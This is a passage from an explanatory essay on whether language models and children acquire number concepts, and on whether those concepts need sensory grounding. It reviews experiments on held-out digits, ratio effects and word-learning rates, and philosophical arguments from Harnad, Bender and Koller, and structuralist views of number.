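None of the models generalised to zero, although they learned to solve new sums that did not involve it. In one run the researchers analysed, when the answer should have been 0, 59% of the model's errors were −1 and 12% were 1. When 0 was one of the numbers in the sum, 41% of its errors matched the result of treating 0 as 4, and 35% matched the result of treating it as 5. The model had learned roughly what the missing answer should be, but not that the symbol 0 stood for it.

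The models improved quickly when the training sums included some zeros. With 64 examples, the model pretrained on filtered text got over 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than a model without pretraining to reach the same accuracy (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%). However, the model saw each of the 64 examples about 160 times during training.

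Zeng and colleagues conclude that language supports this kind of generalisation. It clearly helped here, but the filtered text still contained the count list, the word "zero", and sentences about having nothing left. The researchers had turned most numerals into number words, so "100%" became "one hundred percent", and left common dates and times unchanged. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of language in general from the benefit of text about numbers. It also didn't compare language with other kinds of pretraining data, which might have helped too.

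Other digits were hard for the model too. When Zeng and colleagues held out each of the other digits in turn, the model did best with 4, 5 and 6 and struggled greatly with 9 and 1. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0, 7 and 1. The model seems to have placed a missing digit by comparing it with its neighbours, which is easier in the middle of the range than at the ends. A missing 9 also affects carrying. Zero may thus be hard more because it is at the end of the range than because a number for nothing is a strange idea.

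These models are tiny by current standards. Zeng and colleagues also tried two larger ones, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, which have about a billion adjustable values each. The text they were first trained on mentioned zero many times, so the researchers replaced all the digits and signs with new symbols before training them on the sums. These models failed too. The failure shows that they did not link a new symbol to what they had already learned about zero, but they may still have had a concept of it. The experiments did not let any model write out its reasoning, and they are poor evidence about what the largest models could do.

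### A ratio effect from meaningless sequences

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a model with about 300 million parameters on sequences that contained no language, numerals or anything else from the real world. For each sequence, a program set up a different random network of eight to 32 linked values, which changed one another step by step, and produced one of 256 symbols at each step. The model could do well only by working out each sequence's pattern from the start of that sequence.

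The researchers trained the model on 150 billion symbols, then froze its parameters and gave it numerals counting up from 2. It learned to continue the count. By the three-digit numbers, it gave the correct next numeral whenever there was nothing to carry, but not otherwise. It mastered ordinary carries among the four-digit numbers and carries across several nines among the five-digit numbers.

The researchers also gave it pairs of three-digit numbers, each labelled to show which was larger, followed by a new pair to judge. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% when the ratio was 14:15. When it judged whether the sum of two numbers was larger than a third, its accuracy fell in the same way, from 93% to 62%. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compare this with how preschoolers add and compare quantities before they can calculate.

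The model had never encountered a set of objects or a description of one, so it probably has no sense of quantity. If it has none, a ratio effect cannot prove that a learner has one. But the model did receive written numerals, which already encode size. The first digit of a three-digit number gives the hundreds, and two such numbers usually share that digit when their ratio is close to one.

Suppose the model compared only the first digits and guessed when they were the same. If the pairs are spread evenly over the three-digit numbers, the first digits always differ at a ratio of 1:2, but only about 35% of the time at 14:15. The rule would then score about 68% at 14:15, which is 35% plus half of the remaining 65%. The table compares this rule with the standard model of the approximate number system, using a *w* chosen to match the model's score at 1:2.

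| Ratio | Model's score | First-digit rule | Standard model, *w* = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| 14:15 | 68% | 68% | 58% |

Two scores can't show that the model used this rule, but they do show that a ratio effect of roughly the right size can come from the order of nine digits, which the model could have learned from the labelled examples. In the addition task, the researchers matched the number of digits in the sum and the third number, but this does not remove the information in the leading digits.

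Alternatively, the model may have acquired something like a sense of amount. The hidden values behind its training sequences varied continuously, so predicting the sequences may have taught it to track quantities that rise and fall. The ratio effect fits both this explanation and the first-digit rule, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A better test would use pairs of numbers with the same first digit, or represent each number with an arbitrary symbol.

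Trained language models seem to rely on more than the first digit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that differences in the size of the numbers and their units explained 75% of the variation in models' answers to borderline comparisons, while cues from the first digits and the number of digits explained at most 19%. But *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models judge the similarity of two numbers partly by how alike their digits look. Researchers should therefore control for notation before comparing a ratio effect in a language model, such as the one Cacioli found in Llama, with human number sense.

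### The same doubt about people

Researchers have similar doubts about what adults do when they compare numerals. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, taught students new symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, leaving out 4, 5 and 6. The 19 students in the analysis then chose the larger of two symbols. If they were comparing amounts, the symbols for 3 and 7 should have been easy to tell apart, because their values differ by four. Response times suggest that the students treated the two almost like neighbours. The order of the symbols explained 79% of the variation in average times, while their values explained only 54%.

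Krajcsi and Kojouharova suggest that people learn how strongly each symbol is associated with the answer "larger". In this task, 3 was the larger number in 40% of its pairs and 7 in 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points, which is the same as the gap between 2 and 3. However, the students' errors fitted both explanations equally well. People also find small numerals easier to compare than large ones. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova found in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects* (2016) that this advantage depended mainly on how often a symbol appeared.

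Ordinary text could supply associations like these. Anceresi, Zdanowski and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations*, used embeddings that a simple prediction network had learned from about 11 billion words of Italian. For numerals up to 19, the distance between two embeddings correlated at 0.86 with the difference between the numbers. When 55 students compared single digits, embedding distance predicted their response times better than numerical difference did, but predicted their accuracy no better.

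This suggests that the way people use numerals in text affects how readers compare them, but it's hard to say which causes which. *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* (Krajcsi and Kojouharova, 2026) points out that such a correlation could also arise because a sense of quantity produces similar patterns. The people who wrote the Italian text had that sense, and it may have influenced which numbers they mentioned together.

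These doubts apply much less to infants and to people comparing dots, because a set of dots has no first digit and doesn't appear in written text.

### How much data children and models need

Text models also learn from far more language than children do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears about 1,500 words an hour, or 560,000 a month. At that rate, a child has heard about 24 million words by the age of three and a half, when many begin to pass the give-N task. Fu's small models processed 10 billion tokens, roughly 400 times as much. Zeng's main model processed about 48 billion tokens during pretraining, counting repeats, before it learned any sums.

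Frank analysed checklists on which parents had marked the words their children said. They covered 1,841 children between eight and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age *t* as

$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

If *κ* is 1, every hour of listening counts equally. A larger *κ* means later hours count for more. The estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With a *κ* of 11, a child who is 10% older has nearly three times the odds of saying a given word, compared with 1.1 times if *κ* were 1.

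For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from recorded conversations with children. The models' equivalent of *κ* was about 1, both during a single model's training and across models trained on different amounts of speech. Even with the kind of language children hear, the models did not become more efficient as they learned. Pretraining did halve the number of examples of zero that Zeng's models needed, but that measures how earlier training affects learning on a different task.

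The difference doesn't show that grounding makes children learn words faster. Children hear "cup" while looking at a cup at both 12 and 30 months, so grounding alone doesn't explain why their learning accelerates. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and that they use words they already know to work out new ones. The measures also differ. Parents reported which words their children said, while the models were scored on how well they predicted words.

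*Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard. As the amount of text grew, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text. This gives some reason to think that children need more than words, since the transcripts leave out everything the children saw and touched, which may be where much of that knowledge comes from. But the models trained on artificial text also learned only from text, so some of the gap must come from differences in the text itself.

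Frank's results concern vocabulary in general, and even children learn number words unusually slowly. A preschooler may repeat a new animal's name after hearing it only a few times at the zoo. Children take six to nine months to learn "two" after learning "one", and at Frank's estimated rate they hear three to five million words in that time.

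## Arguments over whether number concepts need grounding

Whether number concepts need grounded experience is partly a philosophical question, because nobody can raise a child without objects and every text model learns from the writing of people who grew up with them. Most of the debate is about words in general, such as "coconut", and some of the arguments are weaker for number words such as "seven".

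### The argument from form

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word only leads to other unknown words. An English speaker might manage with great effort, as codebreakers do, by drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. Harnad thinks that someone with no first language could never manage, even with everything ever written in Chinese. A model trained only on text is in much the same position as this second learner.

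Harnad's solution is to ground a small set of words in perception and build the rest from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight after learning that it is a horse with stripes. If number words work the same way, people need some experience of small sets to give the first number words their meaning, and can then learn what "a million" means without seeing a million things.

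Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply this idea to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is about something outside language. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A word has meaning only through a link to something outside language.
2. Text contains words, but not the things they stand for.
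3. A learner cannot discover a link from data that show only one end of it.
4. A learner with nothing but text therefore cannot learn what any word means, including "seven".

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two people stranded on neighbouring islands who send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. They think the octopus could manage small talk but could not advise on building a coconut catapult or fighting off a bear with sticks, because it does not know what the words refer to. The argument remains influential, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded.

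The octopus is a poor stand-in for a text model when the subject is number, because it has experience outside the text. It has never seen a coconut, but it has eight arms and lives among fish, so it could notice that the islanders' number words behave like quantities it already knows. Its task is like that of the English speaker with the Chinese dictionary, which is hard but not hopeless.

### Competence, reference and understanding

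Competence means getting the answers right. Reference is the link between a symbol and what it stands for. Understanding is harder to define, but it should include some grasp of what the symbol means.

A system can have one of these without the others. A pocket calculator is competent at sums, but its users supply the meaning of the digits. A turnstile's count is linked to real people, but nobody thinks it understands numbers.

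Harnad's argument is only about reference and understanding. He writes that engineers have no reason to demand grounded symbols if ungrounded ones produce all the performance they want. Bender and Koller also predict limits on competence, so part of their case can be tested.

### What became of the test

Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, five times with the words "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that the problem was beyond the ability of "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

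Bender and Koller were wrong to predict that models trained only on text would fail at arithmetic. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix study, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which learned only by predicting text, each got more than three-quarters of their sums right. Those sums used numerals instead of words, but that difference hardly explains the models' success. The newest models do far better, but they test the prediction less directly because their developers also train them on images and graded answers, and Bender and Koller exempt training that gives a model more than form.

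Bender and Koller also argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people keep finding new things to say. In arithmetic, a learner can instead learn a general procedure, as Mohsenvand's small model did.

A defender of the argument can drop the prediction and still claim that a model could get every sum right without knowing what "three" means. But in that case, GPT-2's mistakes are not evidence for the claim about meaning.

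### Meaning as a role in reasoning

One reply rejects the premise that meaning requires a link to something outside language. According to inferential role semantics, a word's meaning is the part it plays in reasoning. For example, someone who hears that it is cold and wet, and infers that it is cold and that it is wet, has learned most of what "and" means without seeing an object called "and". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended a view of this kind for language models in 2022.

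Number words are more like "and" than like "coconut", because their meaning comes largely from the inferences they support. For example, if a box holds seven eggs, it holds more than six, and taking two out leaves five. Language models can make many inferences like these.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that a learner could have any number of consistent systems of representations, and that something must pick out one that fits our world. A learner could, for example, swap "seven" and "eight" everywhere, so that six and one made "eight" and the next number was "seven". Its sums would all be consistent, and in pure arithmetic the swap only changes the notation. The learner would go wrong only when it told someone how many eggs were in a real box.

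Inferential role can therefore explain competence at sums, and perhaps much of what it means to understand them, but not how number words came to apply to objects such as eggs.

### Links through the people who wrote the text

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text itself can provide the missing link. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, according to what a representation is connected with:

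- things in the world (referential grounding)
- sensory or motor representations (sensorimotor)
- other words (relational)
- an understanding shared between speakers (communicative)
- a store of facts (epistemic)

Only referential grounding takes a representation out to the world. The other kinds connect it with further representations, whose own meaning still needs explaining.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's representations to refer to things in the world. To show that they are not sufficient, they imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network trained to predict millions of these recordings would have a great deal of sensory and motor information, but like a text model, it would only have learned to continue records of other people's interactions with the world.

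On their account, reference has two requirements. A state inside the system must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept that state because the information was useful. This history gives the state a function, which it can fail to perform by representing something wrongly.

A text model could meet both requirements. People count eggs and write "seven", so the text carries information about the eggs, and training keeps the internal states that help the model produce true answers. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, the two philosophers rely mainly on fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards models for accuracy, among other things. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in areas with strict rules, such as board games.

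Arithmetic has strict rules too, and GPT-J's helix is a good candidate for a state of this kind. Training produced it, and replacing it changes the model's answers. But the helix may represent only numerals rather than quantities of things, since one of its circles tracks the last digit, which depends on decimal notation. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's representations may not match human concepts.

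Numbers also pose a problem for any causal account of reference. Seven eggs can cause someone to write "seven", but the number seven, if it is an abstract object, causes nothing. Such an account therefore works better for "seven eggs" than for "7 is a prime number". The same problem arises when humans refer to numbers, so it is not an objection specific to machines.

Others doubt this approach. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the right question but considers the problem unsolved. Wolfgang Stegemann objects in a comment on the blog post that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. That is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can refer to things, and they explicitly do not claim that the model understands them.

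### Thinkers without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding* that a being could think without ever having had senses. The thoughts of such a "pure thinker" would get their content from inference. Piantadosi and Hill offer inferential role as an alternative to reference and truth, but Chalmers holds that a pure thinker's thoughts could still be true or false.

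Mathematics is the most plausible subject for a pure thinker, a being that can think but has no senses. It might work out that there is no largest prime number, but it is hard to see how it could find out about physical objects such as coconuts.

If pure thinkers, beings who think without senses, are possible, a lack of senses does not by itself rule out understanding. Their possibility would not settle whether any existing model understands anything. The weakness of Chalmers's example is that we have to imagine beings who already think. He acknowledges that some philosophers would deny that such beings could think, so the example will mostly persuade people already open to its conclusion.

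Harnad still holds the original view. *Language Writ Large* (2024) distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. Indirect grounding works only for a learner who already has some words grounded directly, as in the zebra example. On this view, a text model has no such words, so other people's descriptions cannot ground the words it uses. Harnad's preferred test is whether a robot can do everything a person can, including picking out the things it talks about, rather than whether a program can hold a conversation.

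Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, admits in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993) that nobody can prove grounding to be necessary or sufficient for meaning. An ungrounded system might have meanings, and a grounded robot might lack them. He describes the belief that a grounded robot would have a mind as a reasoned bet.

### Numbers as positions in a pattern

Text may reveal more about numbers than about physical objects such as coconuts if, as structuralists in the philosophy of mathematics hold, numbers are positions in a pattern. Paul Benacerraf gave an influential argument for this view in his 1965 essay *What Numbers Could Not Be*. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in more than one way. In one system, 3 is the set {0, 1, 2}, which has three members. In another it is {2}, which has one. Arithmetic comes out the same in both because it depends only on the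 numbers' positions, such as 3 coming after 2 and before 4, so there is no reason to say that 3 really is either set.

A few rules define the pattern. It starts with 0, and every number *n* has exactly one next number, *S*(*n*). No two numbers have the same next number, and 0 does not come next after anything. Finally, the pattern contains only what one can reach by starting at 0 and repeatedly moving to the next number. Two more rules define addition:

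$$a + 0 = a, \qquad a + S(b) = S(a + b)$$

These rules do not refer to objects. To add 2 to 3, for example, one applies the second rule twice and the first rule once, which gives *S*(*S*(3)), or 5.

Colours also have a pattern of similarities, and Coelho Mollo and Millière use them as an example of things defined by their relations, since red is more like orange than like green. But if every colour name moved one place round a wheel of 12 evenly spaced hues, all the statements about which colours are neighbours would still be true, so those relations alone cannot identify red. Real colours are less evenly arranged, which makes such a shift harder, but even a complete chart of their similarities would not show anyone what red looks like.

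The natural numbers cannot be shifted along their sequence without changing the pattern. Only 0 has no number before it, which fixes its place and then the places of 1, 2, and so on. If a number is nothing more than its position in the sequence, learning the whole pattern is enough to learn the numbers.

Count lists and written sums contain much of the pattern of relations between numbers, and models learn some of it from which numerals appear near each other. Bender and Koller treat arithmetic as something outside language, but text contains much of arithmetic itself, whereas it can only describe the beach in their example of islanders exchanging messages. Their discussion of programming languages supports this reply. They define a program's meaning as the relation between its inputs and outputs, and argue that a model cannot learn this relation from code without examples of both. A written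 sum such as 3 + 5 = 8 gives both the input and the output.

Harnad would reject this solution because he argues that even symbols with only one possible interpretation would remain ungrounded, since somebody outside the system would still have to supply that interpretation. A structuralist can answer that this makes sense for "cat", where the symbol and the animal are different things, but that someone who can use the whole number pattern has nothing else to connect it to.

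### Knowing that these are seven

That answer leaves out the main way people use numbers, which is to say how many things there are. The even numbers 0, 2, 4, 6, ... form the same pattern as 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., even though each step adds two instead of one. A learner who knew only the pattern could not tell whether the fourth word after zero meant four eggs or eight. Some two-year-olds know the order of the number words without knowing which quantities they mean, so they can recite the words but hand over a random handful when asked for a specific number.

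If having the concept of seven includes being able to tell that a collection has seven things, then knowing seven's position among the numbers is not enough. But a learner might not need physical objects to acquire this ability, because people can count anything, including words. A shopping list with seven entries contains seven things, even though a description of a red apple contains nothing red. A text-only model that could correctly give the number of entries in a list would be applying number to actual sets.

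The same model might be unable to count eggs because it could not recognise them, which would be a gap in its knowledge of eggs. Similarly, someone who has never seen a lychee may be unable to count the lychees in a bowl of mixed fruit, but still knows what seven is.

This makes text models an imperfect test of whether number concepts need grounding. If a model learned to apply "seven" partly from seven-item lists, it had a limited kind of grounded experience. Its success would suggest that a learner can acquire number concepts without a body, physical objects or senses like ours, but not that it can do so without encountering any sets.

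### Colour, taste and movement

People born blind show how much language can convey about something they have never perceived. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people with little or no sight from birth respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Blind people may also draw on touch, so language might not be their only source. But a blind person who knows that red is closer to orange than to green still cannot sort unlabelled paints by sight.

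Number is not tied to one sense in this way, since blind people can count what they hear and touch.

Xu and colleagues tested how well language models capture what things are like by comparing the models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. The ratings covered seven general features, such as how exciting, large or pleasant something is; six sensory features, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it; and five features concerning movements of parts of the body. The table shows the number of features on which the researchers found no reliable sign that a model's ratings matched individual people's ratings less closely than people's ratings matched each other's.

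| Model | Trained on images? | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Training on images may have helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features related to vision, and this relationship explained about 70% of the variation in its improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

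But GPT-4 also came much closer to people on taste. Its agreement with individuals about taste was 0.05 standard deviations below their agreement with each other, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5. Neither model had tasted anything, and taste ratings are almost unrelated to visual ones. GPT-4 must have learned more from text or used it better, so some of the older models' failures did not come from limits on what text can teach. All four models are now old.

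Xu and colleagues conclude that humanlike concepts seem to need a good deal of sensory and motor experience. That is plausible for "flower", since much of what people know about flowers is how they smell and feel, but less plausible for "seven", because seven flowers and seven chimes have no smell or feel in common. If number concepts consisted largely of bodily experience, as the strong embodied view holds, they should be among the concepts that text conveys worst. Text models' skill at sums is some evidence against that view, although a model could be good at sums without having the same concept as a person.

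### Proofs as evidence

AI systems have also produced new mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In December, according to Radar Digital, AI agents at Google DeepMind, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Computers checked the first proof and the main theorems of the second.

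These results are strong evidence of competence, and memorising sums could not explain them. They are much weaker evidence that the systems' symbols refer to anything. A proof checker is almost exactly what Harnad meant by an ungrounded symbol system. It manipulates symbols by their shape according to fixed rules, and it can confirm a theorem about numbers without any link to things that people count.

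Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because a mathematician has to choose promising steps from a vast number of possible ones. Many people would call the ability to do this understanding, and a structuralist would have little reason to disagree, at least about pure mathematics. Someone who shares Harnad's view would still want to see a system that finds proofs pick out seven eggs, and many models with vision are unreliable at counting more than seven dots.

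The proofs do not directly refute Bender and Koller, because systems of this kind have usually learned from more than text. Developers often train them on images, which may give them some experience of sets. Developers also reward the systems for answers that a program has verified, and Bender and Koller allow that this sort of information can go beyond form.

But a program that checks answers gives the model no experience of seven objects. If checked answers supply what plain text lacks, then the model needed a way to find out when it was wrong. A proof checker can provide that, just as objects can for children. Zur and Gelman's preschoolers, for example, counted objects to check their predictions.
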